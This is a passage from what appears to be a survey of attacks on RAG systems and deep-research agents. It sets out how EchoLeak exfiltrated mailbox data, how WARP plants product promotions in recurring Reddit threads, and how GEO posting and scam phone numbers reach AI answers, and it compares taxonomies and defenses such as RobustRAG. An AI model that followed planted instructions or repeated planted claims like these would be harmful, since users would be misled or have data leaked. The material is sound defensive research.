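The German agency BSI, in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023), called these attacks an intrinsic vulnerability of language models built into applications. Its November 2025 guide classifies them as evasion attacks. Paganini (2025), in *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, explains that evasion attacks happen at runtime and not during training. Hussain, in *BSI*, a summary of the guide on a cloud company's blog, notes that other authors call the same attacks indirect prompt injections, jailbreaks or adversarial attacks.

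BSI and NIST therefore both distinguish attacks during training from attacks during use, but they have different names for the second group. BSI's category is very broad, covering both a user who types a jailbreak and a stranger who emails someone else's assistant. The guide's summary, reposted in Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), lists many ways the attacks vary, including the goal, the entry point and the attacker's position.

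EchoLeak clearly belongs in this category. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* describes what BSI calls evasion attacks as malicious instructions hidden in websites, emails or code files. The library notice is harder to classify because it contains no instructions and doesn't bypass any safeguard.

EchoLeak also involved evasion in the older, narrower sense. The email had to get past a classifier trained to recognize injections, just as spammers word their messages to get past a spam filter. In white-box PoisonedRAG, the attacker similarly tunes the text to fool the retriever. In both attacks, evasion only gets the document to the model, and the harm comes from what the model does after reading it.

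### MITRE's sequence of steps

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalog of attacks on AI systems that MITRE still updates, largely avoids the choice by breaking attacks into steps. It lists each technique under one or more tactics, the attacker's aims at that step. RAG Poisoning and Training Data Poisoning both come under persistence, the aim of keeping a foothold in a system. Indirect prompt injection is a separate technique under execution.

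The EchoLeak attack can be broken down like this:

| Step | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an email that likely questions will match | Retrieval Content Crafting | Resource development |
| Getting it into a mailbox that Copilot searches | RAG Poisoning | Persistence |
| Having Copilot follow the instructions | Indirect prompt injection | Execution |
| Sending the data out in an image's address | LLM Response Rendering | Exfiltration |

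The library notice needs only the first two steps, and MITRE's definition of RAG Poisoning explicitly includes false information. For the trigger document, the third step might be "triggered" prompt injection, which a user's action or another event sets off. Typing Phantom's trigger word seems to qualify, although MITRE lists triggered injection only for AI agents.

MITRE notes that the effects of Training Data Poisoning may continue after the poisoned data is gone, whereas in RAG Poisoning a planted document stops working once the operator deletes it from the index. Deletion can be difficult in a related technique called False RAG Entry Injection. The attacker writes part of an ordinary document so that the model processes it as a separate search result, but the operator has no separate item to delete.

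MITRE's use of "evasion" also conflicts with BSI's. MITRE's technique Evade AI Model applies only to predictive AI, such as malware detectors. It would cover getting the EchoLeak email past Microsoft's filter, which was a classifier, but not getting Copilot to follow the email's instructions.

### OWASP's two lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit known for its rankings of software security risks, published a new Top 10 for language-model applications on August 4, 2026. Prompt injection came first for the third year in a row despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists "data and model poisoning" fifth and "vector and embedding weaknesses" ninth.

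CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* summarizes the poisoning entry as manipulated pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data, and the ninth entry as RAG systems that leak data between customers or take in poisoned documents. The list therefore places planted documents in the ninth entry even though it calls them poisoned, but "embedding data" is vague enough that the poisoning entry might also cover them.

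A planted document moves up to first place in the list if it contains an instruction. A company that worked through the list in order would therefore deal with the EchoLeak email long before the library notice, even though both exploit the same unguarded route into the knowledge base. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* notes that an injection stored in a RAG collection persists after the session ends and affects every later interaction that reads it.

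OWASP also publishes the AI Exchange, a much longer guide that classifies planted documents more clearly. Its opening chapter, *AI Security Overview*, defines evasion as misleading a model with crafted data and prompt injection as misleading it with crafted instructions. It classifies both as threats from people using the model. Poisoning can affect training data or "augmentation data", which is anything the system adds to the prompt, including retrieved documents, system prompts and an agent's memory. By these definitions, the library notice is poisoned augmentation data, and the EchoLeak email is both poisoned augmentation data and a prompt injection.

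OWASP describes RAG as in-context learning, in which the model learns from the documents when it gets the question. Researchers still dispute how much models learn from their prompts, but the category doesn't depend on the answer, because it is based on where the data is stored and used. The Exchange may have more legal influence than the Top 10, because its contributors wrote 70 pages for a draft European standard on cybersecurity under the EU's AI Act.

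### The EU AI Act

Article 15(5) of the Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must address data poisoning (manipulating the training data set), model poisoning (manipulating pre-trained components used in training), adversarial examples or model evasion (inputs designed to make the model err), confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

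Planting a document is not poisoning under these definitions, because no model is trained on it. The document could count as an input designed to cause a mistake, if "input" includes text that the system retrieves itself, and EchoLeak could count as a confidentiality attack. The classification probably matters little in law, since the general requirement to resist attacks by third parties covers planted documents whatever they are called.

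The requirement does not apply yet. An amendment postponed it to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An ordinary chatbot that searches the web would usually not be high-risk.

### Where the three documents end up

NIST's taxonomy names PoisonedRAG and Phantom directly. The other placements in this table are inferences from the definitions.

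| Scheme | Library notice | EchoLeak email | Trigger document |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
| BSI | Unclear | Evasion | Evasion |
| MITRE ATLAS | RAG Poisoning | RAG Poisoning, then indirect prompt injection | RAG Poisoning, then indirect or triggered prompt injection |
| OWASP Top 10 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
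| OWASP AI Exchange | Poisoned augmentation data | Poisoned augmentation data and prompt injection | Poisoned augmentation data and prompt injection |
| EU AI Act | Possibly evasion | Possibly evasion or a confidentiality attack | Possibly evasion |

No scheme would call the trigger document a backdoor, although it behaves very much like one. For NIST, the reason is again the attacker's capabilities. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input, and Phantom's attacker controls neither.

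### Poisoning or evasion?

The usual argument for the term "poisoning" is that the attacker inserts data in advance, is absent when a victim asks a question, and can affect everyone who asks it for as long as the document stays in the knowledge base.

Some attacks that researchers call evasion also have these features. For example, someone can put stickers on a stop sign in advance to fool an untampered classifier and then leave, and the stickers affect every self-driving car that passes until someone removes them. A better argument for "poisoning" is that a planted document plays the role that training data normally plays. The stop sign is the input the car has to classify, whereas the system consults the planted document to answer a different input, the user's question.

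The argument for "evasion" is that the model's weights never change, so it retains nothing beyond the context. If the operator deletes the library notice, the next answer is correct, whereas deleting a poisoned image after training does not by itself fix the model.

However, an attack can be poisoning without changing any weights. A nearest-neighbor classifier has no learned weights. It stores its training examples and labels a new input by a vote among the most similar ones. Suppose a spam filter of this kind consults the three nearest stored messages. An attacker can get a competitor's newsletter blocked by adding two similar messages mislabeled as spam, and deleting them undoes the damage immediately. Researchers call this kind of attack data poisoning. A RAG system works in much the same way, except that it stores documents and passes the most relevant ones to a language model instead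 of taking a vote.

The comparison works well for the library notice, which supplies a wrong fact much as a mislabeled message supplies a wrong label. It works badly for EchoLeak because a nearest-neighbor classifier can only output a label, so no stored example could make it send confidential data to a stranger. EchoLeak depended on a model that follows instructions and on software that acts on the model's output.

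"Evasion" does not fit EchoLeak perfectly either. In the standard definition, the attacker modifies the input that the model is supposed to evaluate, usually keeping it similar to the original. In EchoLeak, the employee's question reached Copilot unchanged, and the email was not a modified version of another input.

### The case for a third class

NIST lists PoisonedRAG as an indirect prompt injection technique, although Zou and colleagues distinguish it from both prompt injection and training-data poisoning. The attack does not alter the model's training, and its documents supply false knowledge rather than instructions. Zou and colleagues also tested an injected instruction for comparison, and it succeeded less often than PoisonedRAG.

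One solution is to add a third class for attacks on data that a system reads but does not train on. Several schemes already have something similar, such as NIST's resource control, OWASP's augmentation data and the "knowledge poisoning" category in Xu and colleagues' survey.

There are practical reasons to classify inference-time poisoning separately. An operator can remove a planted document without retraining anything, which is not true of poisoned training data. The document's share of the context predicts the attack's success far better than its share of the whole collection. A planted document also sits in a store where the operator could find it before anyone asks the question, whereas in a typical evasion attack the attacker supplies a bad input directly.

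But a class based on storage would still group the library notice with the EchoLeak email, even though the two exploit different weaknesses. It could also lead to a new class for every route into the context. MITRE already has a separate technique for content that an agent's tools fetch, and the definition in MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* is nearly the same as the one for RAG Poisoning. OWASP resists adding classes this way, arguing that RAG is "not a separate threat landscape" and mostly concentrates threats that exist elsewhere.

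A defender would learn more if a taxonomy labeled both where the attacker put the text and whether it works as a statement or a command. MITRE's sequence of steps comes closest to doing this.

### Defenses that each name suggests

Defenders who see planted documents as poisoning will try to keep bad data out, outvote it or find it afterwards, while those who see them as evasion will try to catch bad inputs as they arrive or make the model harder to fool.

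| Defense | Suggested by | How it would work in a RAG system | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance checks | Poisoning | Index only documents from sources the operator trusts | Mailboxes and the open web accept text from anyone |
| Sanitizing | Poisoning | Search the collection for planted documents and remove them | A fluent false document looks like a genuine one |
| Partition and vote | Poisoning | Answer from separate groups of documents, then combine the answers | Most groups must be clean and contain the answer |
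| Traceback | Poisoning | Work back from a wrong answer to the documents behind it | Someone has to notice the wrong answer first |
| Input detectors | Evasion | Check retrieved text just before the model reads it | Attackers can reword the text to get past the detector |
| Adversarial training | Evasion | Train the model on contexts that contain planted documents | The model may learn to reject true updates |
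| Separating instructions from data | Evasion | Mark retrieved text so that the model won't obey it | A false statement contains nothing to obey |

Some of these methods work differently for a knowledge base than for training data. To protect training data, Vassilev and colleagues recommend that a dataset's publisher release a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so that whoever downloads the data can check it. This works for a fixed dataset, but a knowledge base is supposed to change. In EchoLeak, a hash would only have confirmed that the attacker's email arrived intact. Recording who sent each document would be more useful, because the system could then keep outsiders' emails away from confidential files.

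Sanitizing may be easier in a knowledge base than in a large training corpus, where Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poisoned examples may be very difficult. A RAG operator can wait until a question arrives and check only the top-k retrieved documents, perhaps five out of several million. Sanitizing is then almost the same as input detection, so the quality of the check matters more than the distinction between the two literatures. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a result by Tramèr that detecting adversarial inputs is in general as hard as classifying them correctly.

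The partition-and-vote defense, which RobustRAG adapts to retrieval, suits the library notice best. If the model reads five documents separately and only one is planted, the false closing time gets one of five votes. EchoLeak is harder to defend against because it leaked data rather than producing a wrong answer. Voting would help only if the system never put the email in the same context as confidential documents, or if it took no action until the vote was over.

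Separating instructions from data has the opposite strengths. For indirect prompt injection, Vassilev and colleagues suggest filtering instructions out of third-party text, marking which text is untrusted, and training models to prioritize instructions from some sources over others. All of these could have helped against EchoLeak, but none is designed to catch a false closing time. A company that looked up PoisonedRAG in NIST's taxonomy and adopted the defenses from the same chapter would still be exposed to that attack. MITRE's catalog of defenses, D3FEND, gives even less guidance. Its *RAG Poisoning* entry has no "artifacts" defined yet, and the catalog uses artifacts to connect attacks with defenses.

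BSI's advice is broader than its "evasion" label suggests. According to Paganini, it recommends input filters, adversarial training, and RAG with trusted retrieval, the last of which is a provenance defense. Hussain also lists measures from ordinary computer security, such as giving the model only the permissions it needs and having a separate, quarantined model process untrusted text. These measures limit what an attacker gains when an attack succeeds. They would have made EchoLeak much less serious, but they do little about the library notice, because the system has permission to tell the user when the library closes.

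## Planting text on Reddit and Wikipedia to reach deep-research agents

A deep-research agent, such as those offered by OpenAI and Google, answers a question by running many web searches, reading the results and writing a report with citations. Its knowledge base is the open web, which makes an attacker's job harder. Most web pages accept text only from their owners, and a new page created by the attacker has to compete with the rest of the web in searches that the agent words itself. The attacker therefore cannot count on write access or retrieval, but most research on RAG attacks assumes at least one of them.

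Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, looked for pages that anyone can write on and that agents already retrieve. In their attack, WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning), the attacker searches for a topic in various wordings and notes which Reddit threads or other user-generated pages keep appearing. The attacker then adds a short text to one of them, recommending a product. They don't need to know the user's question, the agent's searches or the model that writes the report.

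### Pages that keep coming back

To measure how useful a page u would be to an attacker, Zhang and colleagues calculate its recurrence, the share of related questions for which agent A retrieves it:

ρ_A(u; Q) = (1/|Q|) Σ 1[u ∈ R_A(q)]

Q is a set of questions on one topic, and R_A(q) is the set of pages the agent retrieves for question q. The bracket is 1 if u is in R_A(q) and 0 otherwise. A thread retrieved for 8 of 11 questions has a recurrence of 0.73.

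They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The topics included canceling Comcast's Xfinity internet service, brunch in Detroit, and dating apps for divorced men over 50. User-generated pages made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved. More than half of those pages were on Reddit, while Wikipedia and four other sites together supplied at most 9%. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that the agent retrieved for more than one question. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners.

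These figures probably overstate how far one edit would reach. The 176 questions are 16 seed questions plus ten rewordings of each by GPT-5.1, so a page that recurs across a topic may recur only across versions of one question. The researchers also chose topics where people tend to want others' opinions. On weight-loss supplements, the three agents had only one recurring page in total.

### Exposure, citation and mention

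Let E be the event that the agent retrieves the edited page with the planted text in it, and M the event that its report names the attacker's product. Then:

Pr[M] = Pr[E] · Pr[M | E] + Pr[not E] · Pr[M | not E]

The products in the tests were made up, and no report named one without having retrieved the planted text. The second term is therefore zero:

Pr[M] = Pr[E] · Pr[M | E]

The two factors match the two conditions in PoisonedRAG. Exposure measures retrievability, and the mention rate among exposed runs measures persuasiveness. But a WARP attacker relies on the ranking of a page that other people wrote, so almost all of the planted text can be used to persuade instead of to match the question.

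Zhang and colleagues tested this without changing anything on the live web. Their software intercepted the agents' search results and, whenever the target page appeared, added about 13 words to the end of its snippet, which is normally about 25 words long. The table shows the results for one target page per topic, with GPT-4o-mini as the agents' model.

| Agent | Exposed | Cited | Mentioned | Cited, if exposed | Mentioned, if exposed |
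|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 100% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 72.5% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 60.0% | 37.8% |

The "mentioned" column gives the attack's overall success rate, 22% to 37%. The paper's abstract says 38% to 51% of reports cite the planted text, but in the results that range is the mention rate among exposed runs only. A citation is weaker evidence than a mention, because an agent may cite the edited page for its genuine content.

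Exposure was the bottleneck for citations in Co-STORM, which cited the edited page every time it retrieved it. Although the researchers call exposure the bottleneck in general, the step after it was the larger obstacle to mentions, because on all three agents the mention rate among exposed runs was lower than the exposure rate. Editing three pages per topic instead of one raised the overall mention rates to 41%, 46% and 33%.

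The planted text was more persuasive on some subjects than others. Every exposed STORM report on alternatives to the AAA motoring club recommended a made-up roadside assistance company, but none of its exposed reports on investing recommended a made-up cryptocurrency. On the Comcast questions, longer planted text raised Co-STORM's mention rate among exposed runs, from 15% with 8 words to 72% with 13 and 100% with 21.

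The snippet test favors the attacker because the simulation always included the planted comment. A real search engine chooses which words of a page to show, and may leave out a new comment at the bottom of a long thread. A second test avoided this problem by giving the agents complete Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. The planted text was only 0.5% to 3.9% of what the agents retrieved, but with three edited pages per topic, 18% to 31% of reports still mentioned the product.

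Neither test covered what happens before retrieval, when a moderator on a real site might delete the comment or the search engine might be slow to index it. The researchers also picked their target pages from the agents' own search logs, which an attacker would have only for an agent they could run themselves. They did not attack OpenAI's or Google's agents because that would have meant publishing false text on the live web.

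### A supplement that does not exist

After an early version of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements reported that people were already planting comments there to influence AI answers, and the moderators changed their practices. To estimate the possible damage, Zhang and colleagues then gave Co-STORM 460 questions adapted from real posts in such communities, mostly about substances that US regulators have not approved. The planted text recommended a compound that does not exist.

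The agent retrieved the planted text for 99 questions (21.5%), cited it for 97 (21.1%) and mentioned the compound in 46 reports (10.0%). Among exposed runs, the mention rate was 46.5%, close to the 50.6% in the main test, so the attack did worse almost entirely because exposure fell by about two-thirds. These questions came from many different people, which supports the suspicion that rewordings of the same question inflated exposure in the main test. A one-in-ten chance of recommending an imaginary drug is still alarming, especially since the attack required editing only one page.

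### Blocking forums and screening comments

The simplest defense is to ignore user-generated sites. The measured loss in report quality was small, despite the warning in the paper's abstract that this defense degrades the reports. With eight such sites blocked, Co-STORM's average score from an automated grader fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and its source-diversity score fell from 0.604 to 0.585. Its reports averaged 12.9 citations instead of 14.9 because the agent ran no extra searches to replace the blocked pages.

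Zhang and colleagues argue that the grader mostly measures how well the model writes, so its score would not drop if answers lost first-hand experience. This is plausible for a question about brunch, but they did not demonstrate it. An operator could reasonably block forums for medical questions and allow them for restaurant questions, although a blocklist would still miss smaller sites that anyone can edit.

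The other defenses they considered are meant to detect the planted text itself. Having a language model check every user-generated snippet would increase the number of model calls by an estimated 7% to 11%, but they did not measure how many planted texts the model would catch. Filtering out improbable wording, a common defense against jumbled attack text, would have discarded genuine comments first because the planted text was more fluent than real posts.

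A comparison of finished reports found that a poisoned report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on the same topic were to each other. This comparison favored the attack, because the clean reports answered differently worded questions. Two clean runs of the same question would have been a fairer baseline. An operator who suspects that a report is poisoned also has no clean copy to compare it with.

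### Posts on the live web

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, published text about harmless invented subjects on the live web. They first asked ten AI-search services 120 questions and collected 17,211 citations. The services included ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity and six Chinese services. The 20 most-cited sites received 20.5% of the citations on DeepSeek and 70.8% on Baidu's Wenxin, with the other services in between.

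Next, they tried to open new accounts and post on 22 publishing sites connected with frequently cited sources. On 15 of them, the barriers to opening an account and posting were low or medium. Reddit was one of the harder sites, because it requires karma (points earned from other users' votes) and its communities are strict about deleting posts. So the assumption that anyone can write on a useful page holds better for many other sites than for Reddit, which supplied most of WARP's targets.

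The researchers then posted 27 articles on nine sites that the services often cited. The articles covered an invented concept, an invented product and one side of an existing debate. They contained distinctive phrases and figures so that the researchers could tell whether an answer had used the articles. Within seven days, eight of the ten services had cited an article about the invented concept. Across all subjects and the whole week, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated one of its distinctive details.

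The rates were much higher once a service had found an article, and they depended on the subject. From the day of a service's first citation, 62.9% of its answers about the invented concept cited an article and 32.2% repeated its details. These rates were 36.4% and 4.7% for the invented product, and 18.8% and 3.5% for the debate. Liu and colleagues suggest that existing material on a subject dilutes the effect of new posts. An invented concept is the easiest target because there is no true answer to displace. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether services can find a post than about whether they would favor it over better sources.

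The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. In all five matched comparisons, an article on a frequently cited site appeared in AI answers before its counterpart on a rarely cited one. Even the most successful rarely cited site needed 20 posts to appear at all. A self-hosted blog with 40 posts got no citations in a week.

Deleting the articles after 11 days reduced the citations but didn't end them. ByteDance's Doubao was still citing the deleted articles on the invented concept four days later. Deletion is less effective here than in a private knowledge base, because different companies usually host and index a web page, and the index may keep an old copy.

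### How often AI search draws on Reddit

An attack through Reddit can work only if AI systems read Reddit, and audits differ on how much they do. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) found that two OpenAI models almost never cited Reddit, even on advice questions adapted from Reddit posts. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) found that Wikipedia was the most-cited site across four services, with social media well behind government sites.

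| Audit | Systems | Questions | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Ten AI-search services | Products, technology, news, opinion | Reddit ranked first on Google AI and Grok, with 3.3% of citations across all ten services |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemini Deep Research | 11 topics that suit forums | Reddit received about 7% of citations |
| Zhang and colleagues | OpenAI Deep Research | The same | All user-generated sites together received 0.4% |
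| Goyal and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 | Personal advice | Reddit received 0.4% (18 of 4,932) |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | Politics, health, environment | Social media sites among the 25 most-cited sites received about 2% of all citations |

Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences between companies. The two lowest figures are both for OpenAI models, even though both audits asked about subjects that people discuss on Reddit. Google's systems cited Reddit far more. However, Zhang and colleagues mention an industry analysis of over 4 billion citations that ranks Reddit first across ChatGPT, Google AI Overviews and Perplexity. Goyal and colleagues reached the OpenAI models through the API, which may behave differently from the ChatGPT app.

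When searching was optional, GPT-4o-mini searched the web for only 3.6% of the advice questions and GPT-5 for 20.0%. A planted page cannot affect an answer if the model does not search. Citation counts can also miss pages that a system used without citing.

Even a system that searches only Reddit may not use a new comment. Goyal and colleagues studied Reddit Answers, the site's own AI search, and found that the comments it used had a median score higher than 91% of the comments in their threads. Only 0.5% had a score of zero or below. An attacker would probably need to get upvotes for the comment as well as write it.

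### False champions and false phone numbers

Some of the best-known failures involved no attack, such as when Google's AI Overviews advised people to put glue in pizza sauce after finding an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. Later, to show how easy it was to mislead ChatGPT, a BBC journalist invented the claim that he was a renowned hot-dog-eating champion and got the chatbot to repeat it to other users, as Landymore (2026) recounts in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*. As with the concept Liu and colleagues invented, there was presumably little else to find on the subject.

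Criminals have used the same route to plant false contact details. The security company Aurascape found that scammers had got their phone numbers into answers from Perplexity and Google AI Overviews, according to Gizmodo. People who asked how to reach a company's customer service could end up calling the scammers. In September 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* reported that Israeli experts had identified a campaign called Dark Sourcery that gets fake phone numbers, email addresses and links into AI answers. The report's headline names ChatGPT and Gemini.

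Support phone numbers suit this attack because the whole false answer is a short string of digits, users act on it at once, and the questions are predictable. Two of WARP's seed questions were about the customer service numbers of Amazon and Xfinity, and their topics were among those with the most recurring user-generated pages.

A support number has an authoritative source, the company's website, unlike the answer to a question about the best brunch. A system could refuse to take the number from anywhere else, but it would still have to recognize the real website. Podqi tested chatbots with questions about where to buy some 151 brands, and Landymore reports that risky shopping sites, including ones that impersonated real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against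 it. These sites may well have been built to fool human shoppers, so the test does not show that anyone was targeting the chatbots.

These reports show that the attack works outside the laboratory and that state propagandists also use it. None of them establishes how often planted contact details reach users or how many people lose money.

### Where optimization becomes poisoning

Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of writing and placing content so that AI systems will retrieve, cite or repeat it. It is the successor to search engine optimization, and much of it is ordinary marketing. Liu and colleagues found 13 companies advertising GEO services, and entry prices in the English-language market ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month.

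They also bought the service once, paying a Chinese vendor $14 to promote an imaging technique they had made up. They posed as researchers who wanted more attention for a recent publication. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had put 13 posts on five sites, using accounts that had previously promoted unrelated businesses. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated the invented terms. One purchase on a subject with no competition does not show how often GEO works.

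The vendor would presumably have done the same work for a real discovery, so the technique does not distinguish optimization from poisoning. WARP uses GEO methods, such as authoritative wording, to make its planted text more persuasive. The AuthChain experiments with correct documents showed that similar methods also help honest writers.

A better dividing line between optimization and poisoning is deception, either about the facts or about who is stating them. A restaurant that rewrites its menu page so an agent can easily find its opening hours is optimizing. If it publishes false hours or an award it never won, it is poisoning the agent's answer, even on its own website.

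A covert recommendation is harder to classify as an attack when it is accurate. Suppose the owner of a good restaurant pays someone to praise it on Reddit as an ordinary diner. Every statement about the food may be accurate, but an agent consults the thread for the opinions of people with nothing to sell, and the commenter is only pretending to be one of them. WARP's threat model counts any such covert promotion as an attack, regardless of the product's quality. That seems right, although the harm is much smaller than that of a fake support number.

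A filter that reads only the text can't apply this distinction, because a paid comment and a sincere one may have identical wording. Liu and colleagues suggest checking the accounts behind the posts for signs such as abrupt changes of subject, near-identical posts on several sites, and bursts of activity within minutes. Reddit and other publishing sites hold most of that evidence, while the AI company usually sees only the page.

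## RobustRAG and the defense it takes from training-data poisoning

Majority voting can protect a system from planted text that no filter recognizes. The system takes a separate answer from each source and goes with the most common one, so it doesn't have to identify the false sources, as long as there are few of them. Voting is a certified defense when it comes with a proof that, for a given question, an attacker who controls up to a stated number of sources cannot change the result, whatever those sources contain.

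In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first defense for RAG with a proof of robustness against corrupted retrieved content. They wanted a proof because tests only show that a defense stops the attacks tried, and stronger attacks have later broken many defenses that tested well. Their proof has the same structure as an earlier one for poisoned training data.

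### A vote among separately trained classifiers

The earlier proof comes from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020). Its method, DPA, divides a training set into parts, trains a separate classifier on each part, and gives a new image the label that gets the most votes from the classifiers. A hash function, which is a fixed rule, assigns each training image to a part using only that image's content (in most of the tests, the sum of its pixel values). When an attacker adds an image, the other images therefore stay in the same parts, so only one part and at most one vote change.

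One changed vote can narrow the winner's lead by two, because the winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains it. With v₁ votes for the winner and v₂ for the runner-up, the label cannot change as long as the attacker adds or deletes no more than r images:

r = ⌊(v₁ − v₂ − t) / 2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. If 50 classifiers vote 30 to 11, with the rest split among other labels, r is 9. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because the altered image may land in a different part.

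This guarantee applies to one image at a time. Most earlier guarantees against poisoning concerned average accuracy, which is little help against a targeted attack, such as the one by Shafahi and colleagues on a single picture of a fish. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the vote also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data.

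The last column of the table gives the number of added or deleted images at which DPA could still guarantee the correct label for half the test images.

| Training set | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| The same | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
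| The same | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 39,209 road signs (GTSRB) | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| The same | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

Splitting the training data into more parts gives the attacker more votes to overturn, but it leaves each classifier less data to learn from. Digits are so easy that classifiers trained on about 20 images each still vote well. On the photographs, the guarantee covered 9 images in 50,000, and dividing the data further weakened it. There may not be much room for improvement, since *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, DPA can come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness.

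### How RobustRAG combines answers

RobustRAG never shows the model all the retrieved passages at once. By default, the model answers the question once for each passage, using only that passage, and it may reply that it doesn't know. A planted passage can then corrupt only one of the answers.

For multiple-choice questions, the system counts votes. Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. Xiang and colleagues designed two methods for these answers.

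The first method combines keywords. The system extracts the informative words and phrases from each answer and counts each at most once per answer, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a word many times in a planted passage. It then discards the keywords with low counts and asks the model to answer the question from the remaining ones, without any passages.

A keyword survives if it appears in at least min(0.2n, 3) answers, where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know", so it doesn't need a majority. With ten passages, that threshold is never above 2, so two planted passages that agree can always get their keyword accepted. The model then receives the keywords in alphabetical order without their counts, so its input doesn't show which had more support. A higher threshold makes the defense more robust but also removes more keywords from unpoisoned passages.

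The second method combines the answers token by token as the model writes. For each token, the model computes a separate set of probabilities from each passage, and the system adds them up. If the leading token is ahead of the second by more than a set margin, the system uses that token. Otherwise it uses the token the model would have chosen without any documents. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, so one planted passage can change the lead by at most 1. This method needs the model's token probabilities at every step, and Xiang and colleagues did not run it on GPT-3.5 because it would have taken too many API calls.

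The proof holds even if the attacker knows the question, the model and the defense, can write anything in the planted passages, and can put them at any rank. The only limit is on the number of planted passages. Because the proof doesn't depend on what the passages contain, it covers commands and blocker documents as well as false statements.

RobustRAG certifies a question by working out every result the attacker could cause. In its keyword method, keywords with enough support from clean passages survive whatever the attacker does, and those with too little are dropped even if the attacker adds support. The attacker controls only the keywords in between, so the procedure tries every combination of them and checks the answer each time. It stops without certifying the question if there are more than about 15 of these keywords. Certification also requires clean passages and the correct answer,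 whereas DPA's formula needs only the votes. RobustRAG's procedure can therefore measure the defense on a test set but can't show whether a live answer is safe.

### A vote among ten passages

Suppose a system retrieves ten passages for the question about Harwick library's Friday closing time. Seven support the true answer, six o'clock. One mistakenly gives nine o'clock, and two don't mention the time, so the model abstains on them. Six o'clock wins a plain vote by 7 to 1.

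If an attacker replaces two of the seven correct passages with false ones, the vote is 5 to 3 and the answer doesn't change. Replacing three makes the vote 4 to 4, and the answer is no longer guaranteed. The formula gives the same limit of two, because (7 − 1 − 1) / 2 is 2.5, which rounds down to 2.

Here the attacker can choose which passages to replace. The WARP attack gives an attacker some of this control, because it adds text to pages that an agent already retrieves. An attacker who can only add new documents displaces the lowest-ranked passages. The last column of the table assumes that the two passages without a closing time ranked last and correct passages ranked just above them.

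| Planted passages | Vote if they replace correct passages | Vote if they push out the lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 1 | 6 to 2 | 7 to 2 |
| 2 | 5 to 3 | 7 to 3 |
| 3 | 4 to 4 | 6 to 4 |
| 4 | 3 to 5 | 5 to 5 |

Seven correct passages out of ten is an optimistic assumption. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) measured how many Google results contained the correct answer word for word, and the average was 31% for Natural Questions, 26% for RealtimeQA (questions about the news) and 19% for TriviaQA. With three correct passages and seven abstentions, the correct answer still wins the vote 2 to 1 if an attacker replaces one of the correct passages, but loses 1 to 2 if the attacker replaces two.

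If all five passages in a top-5 retrieval are planted, the attacker wins the vote 5 to 0 and the guarantee no longer holds. PoisonedRAG came close to this in its main tests. The guarantee also depends on the number of planted passages, not documents, so a long planted document could get several votes if the system splits it into several passages.

### Certified and measured accuracy

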